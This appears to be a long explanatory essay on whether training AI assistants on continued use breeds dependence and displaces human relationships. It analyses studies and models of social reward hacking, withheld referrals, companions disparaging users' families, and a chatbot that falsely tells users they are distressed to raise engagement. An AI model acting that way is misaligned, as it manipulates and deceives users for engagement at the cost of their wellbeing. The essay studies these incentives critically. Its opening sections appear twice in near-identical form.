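# Whether AI assistants rewarded for continued use foster dependence and displace human relationships

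## Background on long-horizon assistants and their rewards

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that converse in ordinary language. The companies that run them continually adjust them based on how users respond, and some of those adjustments favour versions that users come back to. Researchers and companies disagree about whether these adjustments make some users emotionally dependent, steer them away from other people's advice, or replace human company.

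Suppose a woman has fallen out with her brother over their mother's care, and she describes the latest exchange to an assistant every night. One reply might take her account seriously and suggest that she talk to her sister, who knows everyone involved. Another might be just as sympathetic but ask what her brother said next and never mention the sister. The first reply includes a referral, meaning advice to take a matter to a friend, relative or professional. Both replies may be well written, and she might prefer either on a given night. Which kind becomes more common depends largely on what the developer measures and how long after the reply they measure it.

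### How a chat model learns from reward

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to produce responses that count as good by some standard, using methods that include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

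Four terms cover most of what follows. The policy is the model's rule for replying, which gives each possible reply a probability given the conversation so far. A reward is a number attached to what the model did. The return is the sum of present and future rewards that training pushes the model to increase (the word has nothing to do with a user's return to the app). The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

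return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose one step is one evening and the model earns one point whenever the woman writes. With γ = 0.9, a message a week from now adds about 0.48 to the return of tonight's reply. With γ = 0.5 it adds less than 0.01, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing.

When a developer rewards single replies, a rater or the user, with a thumbs-up button, judges each reply before anyone knows what came of it. A reward for the whole conversation also depends on what the user writes afterwards, and a reward for later visits depends on whether the user returns the next day or month. The later the reward, the harder it is to work out which of many replies earned it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, observe that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated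 interactions, although people then use them over long periods.

A long-horizon assistant is one whose training or selection takes account of effects over many turns, sessions or weeks. A long horizon isn't harmful in itself. A developer could reward the model if the woman and her brother were on speaking terms a month later, and the referral might then earn a high reward. In April 2025, after withdrawing an update that flattered users, OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The effect of such a promise depends on how the company measures satisfaction, and the easiest long-term measure to collect is whether people keep using the product.

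### How continued use enters

A continued-use reward is any training or selection signal that rises when the user sends more messages, returns or stays subscribed. A developer can use such a signal to shape an assistant in at least three ways, by rewarding continued use itself, by rewarding a trained model's prediction of continued use, or by choosing between finished versions of the assistant's model based on how much people keep using them.

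The simplest way to reward continued use is to include it directly in the training reward. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took the number of turns in a conversation as an indicator of a chatbot's quality and divided the credit among the chatbot's utterances by a formula. In a conversation of length N, utterance number n receives γ^(N−n) × N. The factor N makes longer conversations worth more, while the discount factor γ gives more credit to utterances near the end. These effects can conflict, so the choice of γ can determine whether the opening utterance earns more in a longer conversation. At γ = 0.9, it earns about 2.7 in a 20-turn conversation and 3.9 in a 9-turn one. At γ = 0.99, it earns 16.5 and 8.3.

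Visits on later days are harder to use as a target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines retention on day X as the fraction of users who engage with a chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Measuring day-30 retention is slow and expensive because a company must keep the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days.

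Chai Research runs an app that offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues at the company trained a second, smaller model to predict a user's behaviour from the conversation so far.

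## Background on long-horizon assistants and their rewards

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. The companies that run them continually adjust them based on how users respond, and some of those adjustments favour versions that users come back to. Researchers and companies disagree about whether favouring these versions also makes some users emotionally dependent, steers them away from other people's advice, or replaces human company.

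A woman who has fallen out with her brother over their mother's care might describe the latest exchange to an assistant every night. The assistant could take her account seriously and suggest that she talk to her sister, who knows everyone involved. Or it could be just as sympathetic, but ask what her brother said next and never mention the sister. The first reply includes a referral, meaning advice to take a matter to a friend, relative or professional. Both replies may be kind and well written, and she might prefer either on a given night. Which kind becomes more common depends largely on what the developer measures and how long after the reply they measure it.

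### How a chat model learns from reward

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to produce responses that count as good by some standard, and one method for this is reinforcement learning. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, for reinforcement learning, it gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

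The policy is the model's rule for replying, which gives each possible reply a probability given the conversation so far. A reward is a number attached to what the model did. The return is the sum of present and future rewards that training pushes the model to increase (in this sense the word has nothing to do with a user's return to the app). The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

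return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose each step is one evening and the model gets one point whenever the woman writes. If she writes a week from now, that adds about 0.48 to the return of tonight's reply when γ = 0.9, less than 0.01 when γ = 0.5, and nothing when γ = 0.

When a developer rewards single replies, a rater or the user, with a thumbs-up button, judges the text before anyone knows what happened next, such as how a quarrel the user described turned out. A reward for the whole conversation also depends on what the user writes afterwards, and a reward for later visits depends on what the user does the next day or month. The later the reward, the harder it is to tell which of many replies led to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, observe that developers typically train models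 to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, although people use them over long periods.

A long-horizon assistant is one whose training or selection takes account of its effects over many turns, sessions or weeks. The long horizon is not objectionable in itself. A developer could reward the model if the woman and her brother were on speaking terms a month later, and the referral might then score very well. In April 2025, after an update that made its model more flattering to users, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The effect of that promise depends on how the company measures satisfaction, and one obvious measure is whether people keep using the product.

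### Three routes for continued use

A continued-use reward is any training or selection signal that rises when the user sends more messages, returns or stays subscribed. A developer can reward a model for continued use itself or for a learned prediction of it, or can choose between finished versions of the model by comparing the continued use of each.

The simplest arrangement is to reward continued use directly. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took the number of turns in a conversation as an indicator of a chatbot's quality, and used a formula to divide the credit among the chatbot's utterances. In a conversation of length N, utterance number n receives γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is the discount factor. The factor N increases the reward for long conversations, while the power of γ gives most of the credit to utterances near the end. A longer conversation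 can therefore raise or lower the reward for the opening utterance, depending on γ. At γ = 0.9, the opening utterance receives about 2.7 in a 20-turn conversation and 3.9 in a 9-turn conversation. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 16.5 and 8.3.

Visits on later days are harder to use as a target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines retention on day X as the fraction of users who engage with a chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Measuring day-30 retention is slow and expensive because a company must keep the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days.

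That cost is one reason to train a predictor. Chai Research, the company behind the study, runs an app with chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers trained a small, separate model to predict from the conversation so far whether the user would keep writing. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the predictor scored highest. The chatbot's own weights did not change. In a thirty-day test on new users, a predictor of continued conversation lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. A predictor of whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another version lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two targets lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%.

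The paper is an unfinished company preprint, with an "X" in place of some results, and the model it covers is small by present standards. Its comparison is still useful because it distinguishes long conversations from later visits as targets. People came back more for replies they had not rejected than for replies that kept them typing. Retention cannot show whether they came back because the replies did them good.

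Researchers at Meta used a more distant proxy for continued use, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other signals a developer might use, including whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. The correlation between users does not show that a model trained to collect hearts will bring people back. Even so, a signal given to a single reply can carry information about continued use into training, even when nobody rewards a later visit.

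The remaining route does not change how the model is trained. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI tested many candidate updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, for intelligence and safety, then tried a handful of them on users. According to four employees, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway in April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days.

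The detail about daily visits comes from unnamed employees. OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns" as well as ratings, and that it launched the update despite some testers' doubts because the users who tried it responded well. OpenAI also says it added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so both training and the choice among candidate models put pressure on the update. Choosing among a handful of candidates shapes a model less strongly than thousands of training steps do. However, developers make that choice with every update, and they can base it on real visits, while training has to rely on a prediction.

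OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent, but does look at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. If the return rate helps decide which model OpenAI releases, it is a continued-use reward, even if the training objective does not include it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that an internal OpenAI memo from October 2025 gave a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

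### What the harm would consist of, and how many people it could reach

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is a lack of contact with other people, whether or not the person minds it. Emotional dependence is a felt need for the assistant, with distress at separation, that persists when use no longer benefits the user. Displacement is a fall in human contact caused by using the assistant, as opposed to low contact that preceded it. These need not occur together. The woman with the quarrel may be lonely in a house full of relatives, and someone may see fewer friends because of an assistant without feeling attached to it.

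Emotional use accounts for a small share of the messages people send to general-purpose assistants. Chatterji and colleagues, six of the seven with OpenAI affiliations, classified one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. Zao-Sanders had estimated that therapy and companionship were the most common use, a result Chatterji and colleagues attribute to an unrepresentative sample of online posts and articles. But ChatGPT users on consumer plans were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day.

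Emotional use of AI looks more common when a survey counts people. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants (68%), and few used products built for companionship (5%). The two sets of figures are compatible, since someone who brings up a bereavement once may also ask for dozens of recipes. Classification by topic may also miss some cases, such as a request to redraft an angry message to a brother, which could count as writing. The ChatGPT sample also leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, while Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers.

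Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected conversation histories from active American ChatGPT users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations, yet only a fifth of the 625 participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. Strong attachment appears to be much rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's analysis found potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

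### What a randomized trial can show

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to an assistant every night are lonelier than people who do not. The woman in the example would fit this finding, but her family quarrel came first and may explain both her loneliness and her nightly conversations. This problem is called selection. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, in which case heavy use is a sign of a difficulty it did not cause. In an observational study, which records what people already do, researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or income, but not for a family quarrel they never asked about.

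A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody recorded. A later difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to versions of one model that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much simulated emotion, self-disclosure and investment in a bond with the user they showed. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that introduce people to AI can measure its effects only on new adopters, so they took assistants away from existing users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

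A trial's results apply only to the comparison it tests and the people who agreed to take part. The deactivation study enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who felt unable to stop. Rare harms are also hard to study in trials. If 0.15% of users are strongly attached, a trial with 2,000 participants should include about three of them, too few to draw conclusions from. Observational studies of millions of accounts can identify such people but cannot easily establish what caused their attachment.

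Companies that run A/B tests are already conducting randomized trials on far more people than any university could recruit. They could learn a good deal about loneliness or the displacement of human relationships by asking the same users a few questions about their lives. The outcomes OpenAI lists for its tests are ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use.

### The positions in dispute

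One view is that rewarding continued use encourages dependence, because a system that gains whenever a user returns also gains from the user's need for it and may lose by sending the user to a relative instead. Defenders of assistants reply that these systems add to human relationships by offering support when nobody else is awake and a way to rehearse difficult conversations. They also argue that people come back because they benefit, so that, in OpenAI's words, "Our goals are aligned with yours." A third view, which draws on the work of Zhao and colleagues, is that assistants displace human contact even without such a reward because they are convenient, and people often ask them questions that a friend, colleague or relative would otherwise have answered.

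## The case that rewarding continued use rewards dependence

The view that continued-use rewards encourage dependence rests on an argument about what training selects for. In outline:

1. The way an assistant replies changes how much its user comes to need it.
2. A user who needs it more comes back more.
3. The reward rises when users come back.
4. Training makes replies that earn more reward more common.
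5. So training makes replies that increase the user's need more common.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The developer may believe that people return because the assistant is good for them, and the model need not represent the user's dependence at all. Nor does the argument show whether use does the person good. It works equally well with "benefit from" in place of "need", and both versions can be true of the same assistant. The "benefit from" version is roughly OpenAI's case for treating return visits as a sign of usefulness.

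Line 3 describes things companies have done, and line 4 describes what reinforcement learning does when it works, so only the first two lines need defending.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) draws on the psychology of human relationships. People feel they are in a relationship when each party's behaviour affects the other, when nobody else could take the other party's place, and when each exchange builds on earlier ones. A chatbot that remembers a user's brother, their mother's diagnosis and last week's argument meets these conditions better than one that starts each conversation afresh. People also take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so an assistant's influence may grow as the relationship does. Most of the evidence for this reasoning comes from relationships between people or from single sessions with a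 machine, and the paper calls for studies of longer use.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work, coursework or planning and drifted into personal matters. One participant noticed the change only after wondering "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The researchers attribute part of the continued reliance to design, including validation by default, constant availability and the lack of anything that prompts a user to stop. With 18 participants and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effects of those features from the effects of the participants' circumstances. Several had lost a therapist or moved away from their families.

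Line 2 assumes that a dependent person will keep using the assistant. It looks almost true by definition, since needing the assistant means needing to use it, but someone who realises that she can't get through an evening without it might delete it in alarm. The company would then lose a user because of her dependence.

Line 3 also needs a caution. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), whose first author is turning a personal AI agent into a product, asserts without measurement that companion platforms make more money from longer sessions and deeper dependence. It also points out that sustained use can make an agent better at its tasks, because it learns its user's habits. Rising use over several months is therefore consistent with both growing dependence and an improving assistant.

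### Why a referral loses reward

Suppose the assistant suggests that the woman call her sister, and it helps. The sister talks to the brother, he agrees to take their mother to her appointments, and the woman sleeps better. A reward based on messages or visits doesn't measure any of this, because it happens away from the app. The reward also falls when she spends her evenings on the phone to her sister instead of writing to the assistant, so the assistant receives less reward for a suggestion that helped her.

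Most good help does not reduce later visits. If the assistant drafts a letter to the care home, the letter helps her outside the conversation, but she has just as much reason to come back for the next one. A referral helps by moving the conversation to someone else, so the better it works, the more visits it removes. A referral that fails because the sister never picks up the phone removes almost none. A reward based on visits therefore scores the useless referral above the useful one.

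Training can respond to this by making the assistant mention the sister less often, without any hostile remark about her. The woman is unlikely to notice the omission, and a rater who sees one sympathetic reply at a time has little reason to mark the reply down. Some companion products go further. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed the users' family or friends would not understand them.

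The reward may reflect part of the benefit, because if the advice was good, the woman may trust the assistant more, keep it for longer and bring it other problems. A referral also loses little reward when nobody is available to take over the conversation. For most people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues, the chatbot filled gaps in other support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable, rather than replacing it. The penalty on referral matters most for people who have someone to call, such as a sister.

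### A worked example: Refer and Hold

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Under a policy called Refer, the assistant suggests other people when they could help. Under Hold, it is equally sympathetic but does not suggest them. A user has 10 conversations with the assistant in the first week under either policy. In each later week, a user who still uses the assistant has 6 conversations under Refer, because some have moved to friends and relatives, and 12 under Hold, because the user has come to rely on the assistant. The reward is one point per conversation, and each time step is one week.

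Some users also leave for good. Let *a* be the number of conversations in each later week and *s* the share of users who stay from one week to the next. The expected reward *t* weeks from now, discounted to the present, is a(γs)^t, and adding up all the weeks gives

return = 10 + a × γs / (1 − γs)

Leaving has the same effect on the later weeks as a lower discount factor, since a conversation that may never happen counts for less.

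| Share staying each week | γ | Return under Refer | Return under Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under both | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone, under both | 0.9 | 64 | 118 |
| 99% under Refer, 95% under Hold | 0.9 | 59.0 | 80.8 |
| 99% under Refer, 95% under Hold | 0.99 | 305.5 | 199.7 |
| 95% under Refer, 99% under Hold | 0.9 | 45.4 | 108.1 |
| 95% under Refer, 99% under Hold | 0.99 | 104.8 | 601.0 |

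If only the present week counts, the two policies earn the same and training favors neither. If later weeks also count and nobody leaves, Hold earns nearly twice as much, so training favors it.

In the third and fourth rows, dependence can lead people to stop using the assistant, perhaps because they tire of the nightly talk or a friend remarks on it. At γ = 0.9, the Hold policy still does better, because the extra conversations come early and the departures take time to add up. At γ = 0.99, Refer does better, so a developer that maximised only continued use would send people to their relatives. The two policies do equally well at a γ of about 0.968, where a conversation 21 weeks away counts half as much as one today. The developer would therefore have to care about visits many months ahead for Refer to be the better choice.

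In the last two rows, where dependence makes people stay longer, Hold does better at every γ above zero, and extending the horizon widens the gap.

So the argument depends on how dependence affects the rate at which users leave, and the threshold is high. Because Hold doubles the weekly conversations, if 1% of users leave each week under Refer, about 2% must leave under Hold before any discount factor below 1 favours Refer.

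There is little evidence on whether dependent users leave. Vecchione and colleagues report that recognising their reliance rarely led participants to stop, although some set limits or gave up the chatbot. Many thought the alternatives were worse or too expensive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companion apps which simulate distress make leaving hard because the user loses a source of comfort and feels that she is abandoning someone in need of care. Both papers suggest that dependence lowers the rate of leaving. But Vecchione and colleagues interviewed a small group of people who were already regular users, so their study would tend to miss anyone who had quit early, and the 2026 paper is a theoretical argument about products built for attachment. A general-purpose assistant that never pretends to suffer may lose dependent users faster than those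 products do.

The example also assumes that Hold raises use through dependence alone. A third policy might make the assistant so useful for work, cooking and travel that people used it 12 times a week and still called their sisters. A reward for continued use would favour both policies equally. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to reach from the model's starting point, and we can't determine that from the incentive argument.

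### The theory of users whom a system can change

Machine-learning researchers described the general problem before chatbots were widely used. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a news recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can improve because its predictions get better, or because its recommendations have changed what readers like or driven away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. The paper's title refers to the second case, in which a system's outputs change the population that supplies its inputs. An assistant that makes its users more dependent does the same, because it changes who opens the app next month and why.

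The paper also separates three claims that people often confuse. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learning system if the system, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour at a rate above chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Lines 1 to 3 of the argument, together with a low enough rate of leaving, show that an incentive to cultivate dependence is present. Line 4 requires the incentive to be revealed, which depends on the training method. Whether any particular model pursues it has to be tested in experiments on trained models.

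Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned to the user's preferences. Ordinary methods assume one fixed reward function, R, that captures what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ instead, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions move θ. A system that adds up engagement as it happens is then maximising

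R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

where s is the situation at each step and a the system's action. The person as they are at that moment judges each step.

Their example is a man called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would rate the first theory at −100, but once converted he rates each one at +100. Over three or more steps the sum is positive, so the highest-scoring policy converts him, even though he would have refused at the outset and has no complaint only after the conversion.

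This weakens a natural defence of continued-use rewards, that the company could simply ask people whether they are satisfied. After three months of nightly conversations, the woman may sincerely rate them very highly because she now finds it hard to sleep without them. But the conversations helped to shape the preferences behind her rating. When OpenAI says that its goals are aligned with the user's, it has to mean the user's goals at some particular time, and Carroll and colleagues show that the choice of time can reverse which policy is best. They also compare eight ways of making that choice and find a weakness in each, which makes the incentive hard to correct.

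They prove a general result for a simple case. Suppose a person can be in one of two states, and the system can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the average reward per step after the move exceeds the best long-run average without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough, because the system gives up reward only once to influence the person but keeps gaining from it afterward. Refer and Hold satisfy this condition when nobody leaves, with 12 conversations a week after the move and 6 without it. When people leave for good, the average over an unlimited future falls to zero under both policies, so the theorem can no longer be used to distinguish them. The theorem also assumes that the move is permanent, whereas real dependence can fade.

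Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that short horizons are safe. Lengthening the horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to work, but it also takes delayed harms into account. Their example of a delayed harm is clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Hold can follow the same pattern. In the case where 95% stay each week under Hold and 99% under Refer, with every conversation counted equally over a fixed number of weeks, the two policies tie at one week, Hold leads for any period from 2 to 41 weeks, and Refer leads from 42 weeks on. Hold's lower retention therefore takes most of a year to put it behind. Carroll and colleagues also describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby give the system an incentive to cultivate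 addiction.

Kirk and colleagues apply these ideas to companionship in their paper on socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the user and system change each other. They call the main failure "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what the user wants and perceives in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, but harm the user's long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise and guard against deliberate manipulation more easily than a side effect of a long relationship.

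Kirk and colleagues also describe the risk of a cycle, though they cite no study that measured the whole cycle. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI system, and the attachment may then grow at the expense of human ties. If so, selection and the incentive argument are compatible, since the lonely people drawn to assistants may also be the people on whom Hold works best.

### Overstating the user's distress

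One way Hold could raise use is by persuading people that they are worse off than they are. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models this with a standard tool from economics, in which one party chooses a rule for sending messages and the other knows the rule and responds sensibly.

In the model, a user is in a bad state, where she needs support, with probability p, and otherwise in a good state. She does not know which state she is in, but the chatbot has that information. She wants to talk only if the probability that she needs support is at least x. Since p is below x, she would not talk without a message from the chatbot. The chatbot earns one point whenever she talks, whatever her state.

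The rule that earns the most is to report a bad state every time it is true, and sometimes when it isn't. The false reports occur in a share

τ = p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x)

of the good states, which is as many as the user will tolerate before she stops believing the message. The chance that she talks is then p/x.

If p = 0.2 and x = 0.5, the woman needs support on 20 of every 100 evenings, and the formula gives τ = 0.25. The chatbot therefore tells her that she is in a bad way on all 20 bad evenings and on 20 of the 80 good ones. Whenever she hears this, the chance that it is true is exactly one half, and she talks. An honest chatbot would have had 20 conversations, and this one has 40. It never fails her when she needs support, so anyone who checked only those evenings would find nothing wrong.

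Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves the user no worse off. In their scoring, she gets x for staying away when she is fine and 1 − x for talking when she needs support. Over the 100 evenings, she scores 40 points with the deceptive chatbot and 40 with no messages at all. But they wrongly treat an honest chatbot as equivalent to a silent one. With honest messages, she would talk on the 20 bad evenings, stay away on the 80 good ones and score 50. Deception therefore deprives her of all 10 points that honest information would have added.

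Pahuja and colleagues then suppose that the user has some sense of her own state, which is right with probability α. For her to believe false reports even when she feels fine, their number has to shrink to (1 − α)/α of its earlier level. If she is right two times in three, they fall from 20 evenings to 10. Pahuja and colleagues infer that self-awareness protects people. Their formula for total engagement contains a mistake. It falls to zero as self-knowledge becomes perfect, but it should fall to p, the share of evenings on which she needs support.

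The protection is also weaker than they suggest, because they require the message to convince the user however she feels. Suppose her sense of her own state is right three times in four. A chatbot that follows their rule gets about 27 conversations in 100 evenings. One that tries to convince her only when she already feels low can report a bad state on 60 of the 80 evenings when she is actually fine, and it gets 30 conversations. The chatbot therefore gets more conversations by misleading her when she already suspects that something is wrong.

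The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out dependence that grows over time. The user in the model also knows exactly how often the chatbot misleads her. A user who believed every message would talk to the chatbot every evening, and it would never have a reason to tell her she was fine.

### Whether a model has to plan ahead

One objection is that chat models do not plan over weeks. If a model's training rewarded only single replies, its discount factor (γ) was in effect zero, and at γ = 0 Refer and Hold earn equal reward.

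A developer can make the reward for a single reply depend on later use by rewarding a prediction of that use, as Chai did. But the objection fails even without such a predictor, because somebody still has to choose which version of the model to keep. Krueger and colleagues tested how such a choice affects learners that cannot look ahead. At every step, a learner either cooperated or defected. Cooperating took half a point off its current reward and added one point to its next. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the learner considered only its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

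The researchers then trained many learners side by side. At regular intervals they replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, a method called population-based training. Cooperation often became common, especially in large populations and with short intervals between replacements. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher and the researchers copied them, although no learner had begun to plan.

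A second experiment used a simulated news recommender whose readers changed their interests, and their loyalty to the service, in response to what it showed them. Population-based training improved the predictions faster and shifted the readers' interests further. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own past actions. This worked well in the cooperation test and poorly in the recommender. Both are toy systems. Each learner in the cooperation test was a single adjustable number, and the researchers designed the recommender's readers to change. The experiments show that selection can produce far-sighted behaviour in short-sighted learners, but they don't estimate how often this happens in a chat model.

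An A/B test that compares continued use is the same kind of selection step. Suppose a company has two candidate models, neither of which was rewarded for later visits in training, and by accident one tends towards Refer and the other towards Hold. In the case where Hold drives more people away, a five-week test produces 33 conversations per starting user with Refer and 52 with Hold. A company that compares conversations releases Hold, and if it repeats the test with every update, the small differences can accumulate without anyone mentioning dependence or even thinking of it.

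The same test can also favor Refer. In the fifth week, 96% of users remain under Refer and 81% under Hold, so a company that compares retention releases Refer. Both companies would say they reward continued use.

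## The case that assistants add to human relationships

When people keep returning to an assistant, the company that makes it usually concludes that it helps them. Defenders of assistants agree, arguing that many users have no confidant for an assistant to displace, and that a patient listener relieves distress and lets people rehearse hard conversations. They also argue that a company loses customers and reputation if its assistant harms its users, and that adults may choose their own attachments, even ones other people find strange.

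### Users without a confidant

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, an AI companion app. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, she has defended users' relationships with it, including romantic ones, by pointing to people with disabilities who need a connection. If such a person would otherwise spend the evening alone, an hour with the app takes no time away from other people.

Some users fit this description. Of the 59 Replika users in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 started using the app because they were lonely, often from having few chances to meet people or feeling very anxious around others. Four started because a physical health problem limited their mobility.

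A larger survey gives a more mixed picture. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% of all those surveyed were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also reported medium to high support on a scale of how much help people feel they can count on. Maples and colleagues suggest that Replika itself may have raised that sense of support for some students. Unless that explains the result, most of these students were lonely but still had people they could turn to, so they had relationships that a chatbot could displace.

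Users of general-purpose assistants seem to feel less close to them than to people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes research in which ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they rated, even strangers. Replika users, however, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Even so, an assistant can take up the evenings of someone who doesn't feel close to it.

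### What a patient listener does

The main experimental evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, the researchers assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in different ways and had them rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Some workers chatted with an AI companion presented as a human, and the researchers excluded from the analysis any who didn't believe it was one.

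| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI companion they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human partner did, by 6.8 points compared with 7.1. But the human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment can't show how a companion compares with a close friend or relative. The groups were also small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check. They report that the results held when they included those people.

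In a second, week-long experiment, one group talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, while a control group only rated its loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven sessions, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session. Their loneliness scores after the sessions were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days. Because the control group had no activity during that time, some of the difference may come from having something to do.

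The relief did not build up from one session to the next. Companion users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before their sessions, while the control group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. These figures give no sign that companion users began a session less lonely than people who had no companion. De Freitas himself now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief" in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

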